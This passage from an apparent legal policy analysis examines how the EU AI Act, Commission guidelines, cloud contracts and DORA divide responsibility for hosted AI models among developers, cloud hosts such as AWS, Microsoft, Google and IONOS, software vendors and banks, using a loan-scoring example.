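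Microsoft goes further and says it is adding the disclosures the Act requires "as an AI system provider". For other companies' models sold on Azure, it says only that it is working to tell customers which disclosures are available. Microsoft therefore seems to see itself as the provider of its own products and as a source of information about other companies' models. In a statement carried by the trade site MSDynamicsWorld, it described itself as an upstream supplier of "AI tools, services, and components" that must support customers who build high-risk systems. That description is close to the language of Article 25(4) and would give Microsoft duties without making it the provider of every model service in its catalogue.

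Microsoft's contracts are mixed in the same way. Under Microsoft's terms for Foundry, customers license the models that Azure sells directly, including Grok, through their agreement with Microsoft. But the terms name xAI as Grok's developer and allow xAI to enforce its own acceptable-use policy against Microsoft's customers.

The IONOS argument would also apply to only part of Microsoft's catalogue. InfoQ reports that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic runs Claude. Microsoft would therefore be a plausible system provider for the OpenAI service, but Anthropic would be the better candidate for Claude.

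A regulator could argue that Google is a provider of the Google-managed version of Claude, because Google runs the service, which meets IONOS's infrastructure criterion, and sells it on a Google-branded platform. Google could respond that it is selling Anthropic's model, since customers still need an agreement with Anthropic.

### Becoming a provider by changing the model

A host can also become a provider of the *model* by modifying it. The Act does not say how large the change must be, so the European Commission set out a test in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

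For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on its own examples, falls far below it. Engineers estimate that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, three times over, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/26,000 of the line. To reach the line, the company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens.

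Hosts more often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs faster and on fewer chips. IONOS does this with some of its models and publishes benchmark results for the altered versions. Quantisation is mostly rounding and uses almost no training compute. Checking the result by running the 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would take about 10¹⁷ operations, but running a model is not training. A host could therefore quantise its whole catalogue without becoming the provider of any of the models under the one-third test.

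The line can be much lower for a company that does not know and cannot estimate how much computing went into the original model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission replaces the unknown figure with 10²⁵, the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. For other models it uses 10²³, its indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

| Training compute of the original | Does the modifier know it or can it estimate it? | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
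|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (systemic risk) | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (systemic risk) | No | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (no systemic risk) | Yes | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (no systemic risk) | No | 3.3 × 10²² |

In the last case the threshold falls by a factor of 50. A company that continued training a 70-billion-parameter model on a large collection of text in one language would cross it at about 80 billion tokens, which is within reach of a well-funded project. If the company knew how much compute was used to train the original model, it could use about 4 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make other companies more likely to become providers.

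A modifier that becomes a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. It has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version counts as having systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test for becoming a provider today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

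It is less clear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. AWS, for example, lets Bedrock customers fine-tune models with their own data. The customer chooses the examples and the purpose, while the host runs the training and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a downstream company made the modification, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example.

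The footnote works best when only two companies are involved. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own platform, the developer controls the weights, so the change may count as the developer's own. On a host's platform, it may be that neither the developer nor the customer controls the weights. By the same reasoning, the host could then count as the modifier, even though it has promised not to look at the data used for fine-tuning. The problem is theoretical for now, because customers' fine-tuning jobs are too small to meet the compute test.

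Compute alone may also be the wrong measure. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the modification creates new risks or makes existing ones worse. Under that test, a small fine-tuning job that removed a model's refusal to help with crimes could count as a substantial modification. They also recommend keeping the unmodified model available so that investigators can test both versions to find which one causes a problem. Hosts are well placed to keep it available because they often already hold the original.

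### Hosts as control points

Some researchers started from a different question, which was how governments could oversee powerful AI at all. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, argued that companies renting out large amounts of computing power could act as intermediaries for regulators by securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A cloud company already knows who pays for its chips and how many they use. The paper argued that this kind of information could show whether a customer was training a large model or running one, without anyone reading the customer's data.

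The United States had already proposed part of this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs by them. The reporting part relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to identify cloud customers.

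Much of the reasoning behind these proposals also applies to model marketplaces, although the proposals were mainly about training and marketplaces mostly sell finished models. A host knows its account holders, can cut off a customer or withdraw a model from all customers at once, and may be able to review suspicious prompts. AWS and Google already do some of this for Anthropic's most capable models. A host also serves thousands of customers, so one good safeguard at the host could do more than separate safeguards at each customer.

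This argument has limits. A host that keeps no prompts, as is Bedrock's default for Claude Opus 5, has chosen not to see most misuse, and many customers have good reasons to want that. When the developer runs the service, it is better placed than the host to prevent misuse, and for downloaded models there may be no one who can. More importantly, being able to prevent harm does not make a company a provider under Article 3(3). The argument is a good reason for lawmakers to give hosts duties, but a poor guide to the duties they have now. It would support a customer-identification rule or a duty to report incidents just as well as the IONOS reading, and perhaps better, because those duties would match what hosts can do.

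### Which authority would supervise the host

If a hosted service is an AI system, its supervisor depends on whose model it uses. Article 75, which the European Union amended in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own or its group's model, and generally leaves the rest to national market surveillance authorities. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

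IONOS's hub offers models that other companies developed, so national authorities would supervise the hub as a system, while the AI Office would still supervise the models' developers. For Bedrock, the AI Office would supervise the service when a customer calls Amazon's Nova, and national authorities would supervise it when the same customer switches to Anthropic's Claude. A filter that Amazon applied to both models could come under both supervisors.

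The AI Office's power has exceptions even when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. These include AI in products that EU safety law covers, systems for critical infrastructure and certain systems that financial institutions provide. The power also extends to deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. If a bank used a service that Amazon built on its own model, Amazon would answer to the AI Office, but national authorities would still supervise the bank's own conduct.

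Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, which reproduces the amended text, has a rule for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. A hosted service that a bank could use to score loan applicants might well be one of these systems.

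A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's exclusive power can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. In late 2026, the Commission was still preparing the procedural rules for the AI Office's cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, supports the draft's main safeguards but asks for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. These could include hosts, which may hold evidence about developers whose models they sell.

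## The case that the customer stays responsible

Cloud companies' contracts put most of the responsibility for using a hosted model on the customer. Defenders of this arrangement can accept that the developer is the model's provider, but they argue that whoever deploys the model should answer for the results, as a shop that rents a server answers for the website it runs there. In the loan example, the vendor and the bank would be responsible for how the software treats applicants, and the host only for keeping its service secure and running.

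### Shared responsibility in the cloud

The idea comes from computer security. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services (security "of" the cloud), and customers protect what they put on those services (security "in" the cloud). The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server has to update the operating system, look after its own applications and configure the firewall. A customer that only stores files leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who can open the files and whether to encrypt them.

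Dividing responsibility between AWS and its customers is sensible because AWS can guard its data centres and customers can repair the programs they wrote, but neither can do the other's task.

Microsoft has extended the idea to AI by separating the platform that runs a model, the application built on that platform and the way people use the application. Security duties generally fall to whoever performs the tasks in each layer. A Microsoft e-book describes how this division of duties changes with what the customer buys.

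| What the customer buys | What Microsoft looks after | What the customer looks after |
|---|---|---|
| Machines to run its own model | The infrastructure | The model, the data and the application |
| A hosted model to build on | The infrastructure and the model platform, including filters for harmful prompts and answers | The application it builds and how people use it |
| A finished assistant, such as Copilot | The platform and the application | How people use the assistant, and the data they put in or get out |

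The vendor in the loan example is in the second row. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products such as Copilot because these leave the customer with the least responsibility. Microsoft would also sell more if organisations followed this advice.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, calls the cloud model "a highly relevant blueprint" for deciding who is accountable when AI goes wrong, including for ethical failures and intellectual property infringement. But a lending program can be secure and still treat applicants unfairly, and a list of security tasks does not show who should have noticed the unfair treatment.

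The shared responsibility model also assumes two parties, the cloud provider and the customer, but a hosted AI model often involves a third, its developer. The server that AWS rents out is AWS's own product, but Claude is Anthropic's. Claude's behaviour therefore does not fit well under either "security of the cloud", which is AWS's responsibility, or "security in the cloud", which is the customer's. The contracts mostly leave the risk with the customer.

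### What customers agree to

Clause 1.23 of the service terms that AWS (2026) updated on 11 May covers all of the company's AI services, "including third-party models". It requires customers to ensure that their use complies with all applicable laws and the AWS Responsible AI Policy. That policy, which AWS (2025) last updated in January 2025, bans uses such as intentional deception, unlawful tracking and impersonating people without their consent.

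Clause 50.2 makes the output of an AI service the customer's content. Customers benefit from this because they need to be able to use what they have paid for, but it also makes them answerable for the output. If AWS reasonably believes a customer's content is unlawful, it can ask the customer to remove it, and can remove it itself if the customer does not act within two business days. If the model writes a defamatory letter to a loan applicant, the letter is the vendor's content under these terms, not Amazon's or Anthropic's.

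AWS has revised its terms since May. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has captured 26 versions, the latest dated 13 October 2026, and counts 12 significant changes. The August changes it describes concern account sign-up and professional services, not AI models.

Clause 50.12.1 labels other companies' models "Third-Party Content", and a customer accepts the developer's terms by using the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists these terms and names the seller of each model. Anthropic sells the Claude models, but AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, under the licence published with each one. A customer in the EU that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore has a contract with Anthropic's Irish company, even though AWS runs the model and sends the bill. These sales arrangements make it easier to argue that Anthropic supplies Claude, and harder to argue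 that AWS is only a sales channel for Qwen.

Under Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, Anthropic must follow the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer must follow those that apply to using it. The customer must also follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information about its identity and use. It must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and when a person should review them, and warn its own users that factual statements may be false. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise that the answers are accurate. Apart from some indemnities, mainly for copyright and other intellectual property claims, the customer bears most of the risk of a wrong answer.

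Google and Microsoft use similar arrangements for some models, such as the Google-managed Claude and xAI's Grok on Microsoft Foundry. One Google Cloud master agreement for public bodies makes the customer responsible for consents and notices. Google Cloud can also suspend customers who abuse Google's own language models.

These contracts are good evidence of what the companies want, but they do not bind regulators. Clause 1.23 covers only the customer's use of a model, and a customer's promise to obey the law does not release AWS or Anthropic from any duty that the AI Act imposes on them directly.

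### What only the customer knows

The best reason for holding customers responsible is that nobody else knows what they are using the model for. Two customers could send Bedrock nearly identical prompts asking for a summary of someone's bank transactions. One might use the summary in a budgeting app and the other to help decide whether the person gets a loan. Only the second use is high-risk under the AI Act, but the host would have trouble telling the two uses apart.

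Even if the host read every prompt, it would also not know who the applicants are, what happens to those the bank rejects, or whether the loan officer reads the model's assessment before clicking a button. The vendor and the bank know these things and can change them. The vendor can adjust how the software turns an assessment into a score, and the bank can require a second person to review rejections or give applicants a way to complain.

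The Act's high-risk rules reflect this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to assess whether that purpose is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment.

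The argument from the customer's knowledge is much weaker when the fault is in the model itself. Suppose a model gives slightly worse assessments to applicants with foreign-sounding names. A careful vendor could discover this by testing, but it could not find the cause in the training data or repair a model it can only call over a network. It could add a safeguard, such as removing names from the prompts, but every other vendor using the same model would have to find the problem separately, whereas the developer could fix it once.

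### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act makes some customers responsible as providers, even if they bought the system from someone else. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations.

| What the company does | How it could happen in the loan example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | The bank sells the vendor's scoring software to other lenders under its own brand |
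| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The bank retrains the software on its own lending records in a way that the vendor did not plan for |
| Changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | The bank sets up a general office assistant to rank loan applicants |

In the first situation, the bank and the vendor can agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. The Commission mentions this possibility only for branding. In the second, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk rules) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

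These duties are heavy for a bank that only meant to buy an office assistant. It would have to manage the system's risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. Official European standards would make this easier, because a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

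If the vendor buys access to a bare model and builds the scoring software itself, it is the software's provider under the Act's ordinary definition. If the hosted service is already an AI system, as IONOS argues, the vendor becomes its provider under Article 25(1) by giving it a high-risk purpose. The vendor is responsible for the scoring software in both cases, so this part of the argument for customer responsibility does not depend on the host's legal status.

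The case is harder when a loan officer, against the bank's rules, pastes an application into a general assistant and asks whether to approve it. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from misuse that its provider could reasonably foresee, and it is not clear that one employee's misuse means the bank has changed the purpose. The Commission has left detailed examples to its separate guidelines on Article 25.

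### Terms that forbid high-risk use

A company that sells a general-purpose AI system might try to leave the high-risk duties with its customers by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, this is not enough if the company's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes those uses. For example, banning credit scoring in the terms would not be enough if the company advertised the product to banks for assessing borrowers. The Commission wants any restriction to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials.

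Paragraph 12 also affects suppliers that do not mention high-risk uses. If a supplier presents its system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk before any customer did anything with it.

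This would sometimes reverse the effect of Article 25(1). Its rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the bank bought a general assistant whose intended purpose already included ranking loan applicants, using it for that would not change its purpose. The supplier would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank would only be its deployer.

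The hosts' position again depends largely on whether they are selling a system. If Bedrock were a system, clause 50.6 of the AWS terms would not by itself keep it out of the high-risk category. The clause warns customers against using AI services in critical systems that could cause injury, and against relying on them alone for clinical decisions, but it does not mention credit or recruitment. IONOS could be more exposed because it calls its hub a system and suggests it for credit applications.

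Suppliers will probably respond by repeating their bans on high-risk use in their sales material and documentation. A bank that then used a general assistant to rank applicants would be changing the assistant's purpose, and so would become its provider.

The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have done so by late November.

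### Whether customers can inspect, negotiate or leave

The main objection to making customers responsible is that they take on these duties for a product they cannot look inside, on terms many of them cannot change. AWS forbids customers to extract a model's weights or reproduce its training data, and Anthropic forbids reverse engineering. Customers may test a model, but clause 1.8 of the AWS terms requires anyone who benchmarks a service to give AWS all the information needed to replicate the test. Read literally, this could require a bank that tested the model on real loan applications to give AWS those applications.

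The terms can also change faster than a customer can respond. Anthropic can amend its Bedrock terms 30 days after posting the new version, or immediately if the law has changed, and can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. A vendor might need much longer to find another model and reassess its scoring software. AWS can change or discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, and promises prior notice of discontinuation only "where practicable".

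Large customers can probably negotiate better terms, since Anthropic's terms allow amendments signed by both sides and AWS's terms recognise separately agreed contracts. A small software vendor is unlikely to get either. The bank has even less influence over the terms because it signed only the vendor's contract. Schnurr observes that AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the fixed roles in the Act.

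Cloud companies can reply that customers choose their suppliers and can choose different ones. AWS advises customers to choose services carefully because their responsibilities depend on which ones they use. The reply is fair for a vendor that has not yet built its product. Such a vendor can compare dozens of developers in one catalogue. It can also install an open-weight model, keep the same version for years and test it as much as it likes. If it wants a host that accepts more responsibility, it can go to IONOS.

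The reply is less convincing once the product is on the market. A vendor that moved from Claude on Bedrock to the Google-managed version would still be subject to Anthropic's terms. An open-weight model would give the vendor more control, but the vendor would have to secure and run it. From December 2027, replacing the model inside a high-risk system could count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment.

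The bank can choose between vendors, but it needs to know which model and host each one uses. The vendor's weak bargaining position does not excuse the bank, because banks remain responsible to their regulators for services they outsource. The applicants cannot choose the model, and may not know that the bank uses one.

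## The case for duties on every company in the chain

No company in the chain has all the information it would need to take full responsibility for a hosted model. The developer may never see the prompts, the host does not know what the answers are for, and the customer cannot look inside the model. Some researchers conclude that accountability cannot rest with a single role, and that every company that shapes the result should have its own duties.

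### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. Teams write most software, often with components from other organisations, so there may be nobody to answer for a failure. She also observed that software companies claimed strong ownership rights over their programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs did. Anthropic's "as is" terms for Claude on Bedrock follow the same pattern.

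Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that cloud computing has made the problem harder. A software company used to assemble components into a product and sell it whole. Many products now depend on services that other companies run on their own machines and continue to control, and they work only if data passes between those companies.

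The companies in the chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, a camera system might send an image to a facial recognition company only if another service detects a face. Similarly, the loan vendor could send short applications to a cheap model and long ones to a more capable model from a different developer, so two people who applied on the same morning might be scored by different companies' models.

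Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which a company explains its conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. This works only if the body questions the right company. They think some companies in a chain are more responsible than others, and they would focus less on a supplier the customer could replace without changing the result. By that test, a host that only handles billing matters less than one that filters the model's answers.

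They offer no concrete rules, and part of their criticism of the AI Act is out of date because it addresses a draft. Under that draft, a customer could take on duties about training and testing while the company that built the model had none. The final Act gave developers of general-purpose models duties of their own.

### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain the accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. In the loan example, if the vendor uses Claude through Bedrock with the default settings, the horizons look roughly like this:

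| Company | What it can see | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The scores, the loan officer's decisions and the vendor's contract | Which model and host the vendor uses |
| Vendor | The prompts, the answers, and the host's and developer's terms | The training data, and what the loan officer does with a score |
| Host | The vendor's account, its volume of use and the running model | The bank, the purpose of the prompts and the training data |
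| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The prompts, the bank and the applicants |

Assessing the risks properly requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how the bank uses it, and none of the four knows both. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that risk assessment is a suitable way to govern AI services. That seems too strong, because a vendor can find many faults by testing its software without seeing the training data, and companies can pass some of the missing knowledge along the chain in documents. Still, an assessment by one company using only its own information will have gaps.

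One remedy under discussion is to make AI companies ask new customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks already must. A host that asked would learn about the vendor's scoring software, but it would learn about the bank only if the vendor told it. These checks would therefore let the host see at most a step or two further down the chain.

### AI supply chains as graphs

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar ideas mathematically, using a graph with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from one to another when someone used the first to produce the second. If a company can see only a certain number of steps back, any connection beyond that distance is a "hidden interaction". For example, a vendor might fine-tune a model on a dataset without knowing that the developer had already trained on much of it. The model could be overconfident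 about cases that resemble that data.

The researchers, at MIT and Stanford, then tested two consequences. Their first study was about explanations. A law might require the last company in a chain to explain a decision, even though the company can examine only its own model and has to rely on its suppliers' explanations of theirs. In the study, each explanation was a linear approximation, which estimates how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. The last company combined these using the chain rule from calculus.

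Every estimate contains some error, and the errors can compound. For a straight chain of *d* models, the researchers proved that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × e + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where *e* is the expected squared error at the far end of the chain. The constants C₃ and C₄ depend on the size of the models' inputs, how noisy the estimates are and how sharply the models respond to small changes. If C₃ were 2, a chain of four models would have a limit of 8e + 7C₄. If C₃ were below 1, the original error would fade along the way, so a long chain is not always a bad one.

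The team also ran simulations with small neural networks trained on artificial data, comparing the combined explanation with one calculated from access to every model. The two explanations differed more when the chains were longer or each model had more suppliers. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision, so a rejected loan applicant could spend months improving the wrong thing.

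A vendor using a hosted model may be able to avoid this problem by running hundreds of slightly altered versions of an application through the whole system to see what affects the score. Hopkins and colleagues set this option aside because it could raise costs by orders of magnitude. But if each run cost one cent, a thousand would cost ten dollars, which a lender could afford for a disputed refusal, even if not for every applicant.

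Their second study examined how a developer's choices limit the companies that build on its model. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, treating the background as a stand-in for a sensitive trait such as race. They trained the original models under fairness constraints of varying strength, then fine-tuned them, sometimes towards different fairness goals. Stronger constraints on the original model left the fine-tuned models with worse combinations of accuracy and fairness. The original constraint also had more effect than the one applied in fine-tuning.

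The researchers changed only the last layer of each model during fine-tuning, which left little room to undo earlier choices. Results from bird pictures may also not apply to loan applications. Still, a vendor that only sends prompts to a hosted model has even less room to undo those choices, so the study supports giving developers duties that a careful vendor cannot perform for them.

Neither study supports duties on hosts as directly. The researchers included only models and datasets in their graphs and left computing power for later work. A host that runs an unaltered model therefore does not appear in the graphs, but it would if it altered the model, for example by quantising it.

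### One company before the sale, everyone afterwards

Meyers and colleagues propose a principle they call value-chain neutrality, under which the law should not favour one way of dividing work between companies over another without a good reason, such as clear accountability. On this principle, a vendor should not face different rules merely because it calls a model through Bedrock instead of downloading it.

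Meyers and colleagues accept clear accountability as a reason to put one company in charge before a product goes on sale, because the risks it must check are largely known in advance. Once people are using the product, harm can occur in ways nobody foresaw, and cooperation may matter more than fixed roles. At that stage, they would make each company responsible for ensuring that every company in the chain, including itself, has the information it needs to answer for its part. A regulator or an injured person could approach any company in the chain.

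They also identify a gap that this principle would fill. If a general-purpose model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require the developer and the companies that build on the model to tell each other about serious incidents. Hosts already have relationships with both sides, so they could pass on warnings about incidents and security flaws and tell customers about model updates. This is one of the more practical suggestions for hosts because they already have the contact details and would not need to read anyone's prompts.

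The proposal is vaguer about enforcement. Meyers and colleagues prefer general principles, guidance from the AI Office and industry-run databases like those that aviation and cybersecurity use to share reports of problems. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, would probably find this easier to accept than fixed duties. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not specify what happens to a company that withholds information, and they recommend clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes. Until those exist, a small vendor would have little recourse against a hyperscaler that ignored its questions.

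*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) starts with firms that are already regulated, such as banks, and their use of AI agents, which plan their own steps towards a goal and can act without a person's approval. Under its proposal, a bank would remain primarily responsible for what its agent does, but regulators would also consider what each supplier contributed to the risk, what it knew, and whether it could have prevented the harm.

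Reed and colleagues argue that the bank needs this help because it cannot manage risks that its suppliers keep confidential or have not noticed. Some risks also appear only when parts from different companies interact. They suggest that regulators could require firms to obtain information and promises from suppliers by contract, or could regulate important suppliers directly. UK financial regulators do both. However, suppliers may refuse to make promises about agents whose behaviour they cannot predict, and if many countries regulate the same supplier directly, their rules could contradict each other. Microsoft funded this research as well, though the proposal would bring more of Microsoft's business under regulation.

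In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) puts more weight on communication in both directions. Regulators would require suppliers to pass information down to the companies using their products, and make sure that those companies could report problems back up to whoever is best placed to fix them. Brown points out that the company facing the public may be a small business that cannot fix the fault itself.

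### What Article 25(4) already requires

Article 25(4) imposes a limited duty of this kind. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The agreement must be based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, and suppliers can still protect their trade secrets.

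The loan vendor would need these agreements with its suppliers but cannot rely on the duty yet. The high-risk rules do not start until December 2027, and Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the penalties are on hold.

Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify the help in more detail. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. According to the text on myctrl.tools, it must take account of contract requirements in particular sectors when drafting them. Good terms would make it easier for a small vendor to ask for more than a hyperscaler's standard contract offers, but the hyperscaler could still refuse.

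Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Under a literal reading of the rule, a vendor that downloads an open-weight model to score loan applicants must have a written agreement with a developer that may not know the vendor exists. The model comes with a written licence, but such licences do not usually promise any help. If a host ran the model, the vendor would at least have a company to contact.

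It is less clear whether the host must enter into an agreement. Meyers and colleagues doubted that the article covers platform operators, because it refers to companies that supply components, not to the platforms through which others supply them. The answer probably depends on how the vendor gets the model.

| Way of delivery | Who supplies the model | Whether the host probably owes an agreement |
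|---|---|---|
| Host-run service | The host or the developer, depending on the contract | Yes, because running the model is itself a service |
| Developer-run service | The developer | Doubtful if the host only handles login and billing |
| Self-deployment | The developer, under its licence | Possibly, for the rented machines |
| Download | The developer, under its licence | No, if the repository only stores the files |

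The case for including the host is strongest when it both runs and sells the model, as AWS does with Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock. A host could reply that lawmakers did not mean to include every supplier of computing power, since the vendor would then also need an agreement with its electricity company. One sensible limit would be to include only suppliers that have information the vendor needs to comply. The electricity company has no such information, but a host knows which version of the model it runs and which filters it applies.

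Even if the article covers hosts, it applies only to high-risk systems, so a vendor that used the same model for a budgeting app would get nothing from it. It also requires agreements only between the vendor and each supplier, not between the host and the developer. The bank is not a party to any of these agreements, so the article extends the vendor's accountability horizon but not the bank's.

Meyers and colleagues object, conversely, that the duty covers too many suppliers. High-risk systems often rely on numerous components whose makers did not intend them for such uses. Some suppliers may refuse to sign because they fear liability, even if their component hardly affects safety. The open-source exemption removes much of this burden, since a large share of the small components in modern software are free libraries. The remaining components are mostly commercial services, which a vendor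 needs contracts for anyway.

### Whether everyone can blame someone else

If every company is responsible, each can blame another. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call this a "nobody's fault" environment. The company selling the product blames an update to the model, the developer blames the way the seller integrated it, and the injured person goes from one support desk to another. Their study analyzes how such chains work and does not measure how often this happens.

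According to Meyers and colleagues, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, companies that built AI systems argued that they could not be responsible for risks in the model, and model developers replied that the risks became real only inside somebody else's system. Lawmakers created separate duties for general-purpose models partly to avoid this kind of mutual blame.

Meyers and colleagues think that fixed roles can themselves encourage companies to blame each other, because a company that does not fit a role neatly can argue that the duty belongs to someone else. Requiring every company to share information would leave less room for that argument. This is a fair reply about information, but their wording creates a new problem. If each company must ensure that all the others are informed, and the bank does not know which model its software uses, then the vendor, the host and the developer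 have all failed, and a regulator would still have to decide which failure mattered.

Reed and colleagues argue more firmly that the bank stays accountable whatever its suppliers did. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence. The authority was blaming its own system, so the case does not settle how to divide responsibility among suppliers, but it does suggest that a regulator can hold one organisation to account without first tracing every cause.

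EU data protection law also shows that several companies can share responsibility without each being responsible for everything. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, the Court of Justice has held that more than one company can be a controller, the party mainly responsible for how personal data is used. A company can be a controller without having access to the data, but it generally answers only for the stages it influences. The companies' actual conduct matters more than their contracts. But joint controllers have to agree who does what, which is difficult when they do not know about each other.

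Someone also has to check that suppliers keep their signed promises. Brown describes a Brazilian police investigation into illegally mined gold that may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the technology companies had codes of conduct for their suppliers. A written agreement under Article 25(4) could fail in the same way without such checks.

Specific duties would probably make it harder for the companies to blame one another than a general duty to cooperate would. Suppose the bank starts rejecting more applicants in March, and the vendor suspects that the hosted model has changed. If the host had to record each change and notify its customers, the vendor could compare the dates, rerun its old test cases and see whether the scores had changed. If they had not, the vendor would have to look at its own software and the bank at its applicants. Without the host's record, each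 of the three could offer a plausible explanation for the rise in rejections.

Companies can share only the records they have kept, and they have a reason not to keep them. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that monitors carefully can produce evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can claim ignorance. A duty to share only existing information would therefore favour the host that records least. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring hosts to log model versions, filter settings and the dates of changes, which would not involve storing an applicant's details.

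## How financial rules follow a service down a chain of subcontractors

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies to record which companies are involved in supplying the technology they buy. The law is meant to keep financial companies running when their technology fails or is attacked. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services in general, so it can apply to a hosted AI model without any special rules for AI. Under DORA, a supplier of these services is called an "ICT third-party service provider", a term unrelated to "provider" in the AI Act.

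Duties under the AI Act can pass from one company to another, but under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that buys ICT services to run its business remains "fully responsible" at all times for complying with DORA and financial services law. In the loan example, the bank could not satisfy its supervisor by blaming the vendor, the host or the developer.

### Which services the strict rules cover

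DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". According to Mondaq's *European Commission Clarifies Definition of ICT Services Under DORA*, the definition is broad under official guidance, and each firm has to assess its own contracts. A hosted model that answers requests all day easily meets the definition, but a model that a firm downloads once and never updates may not.

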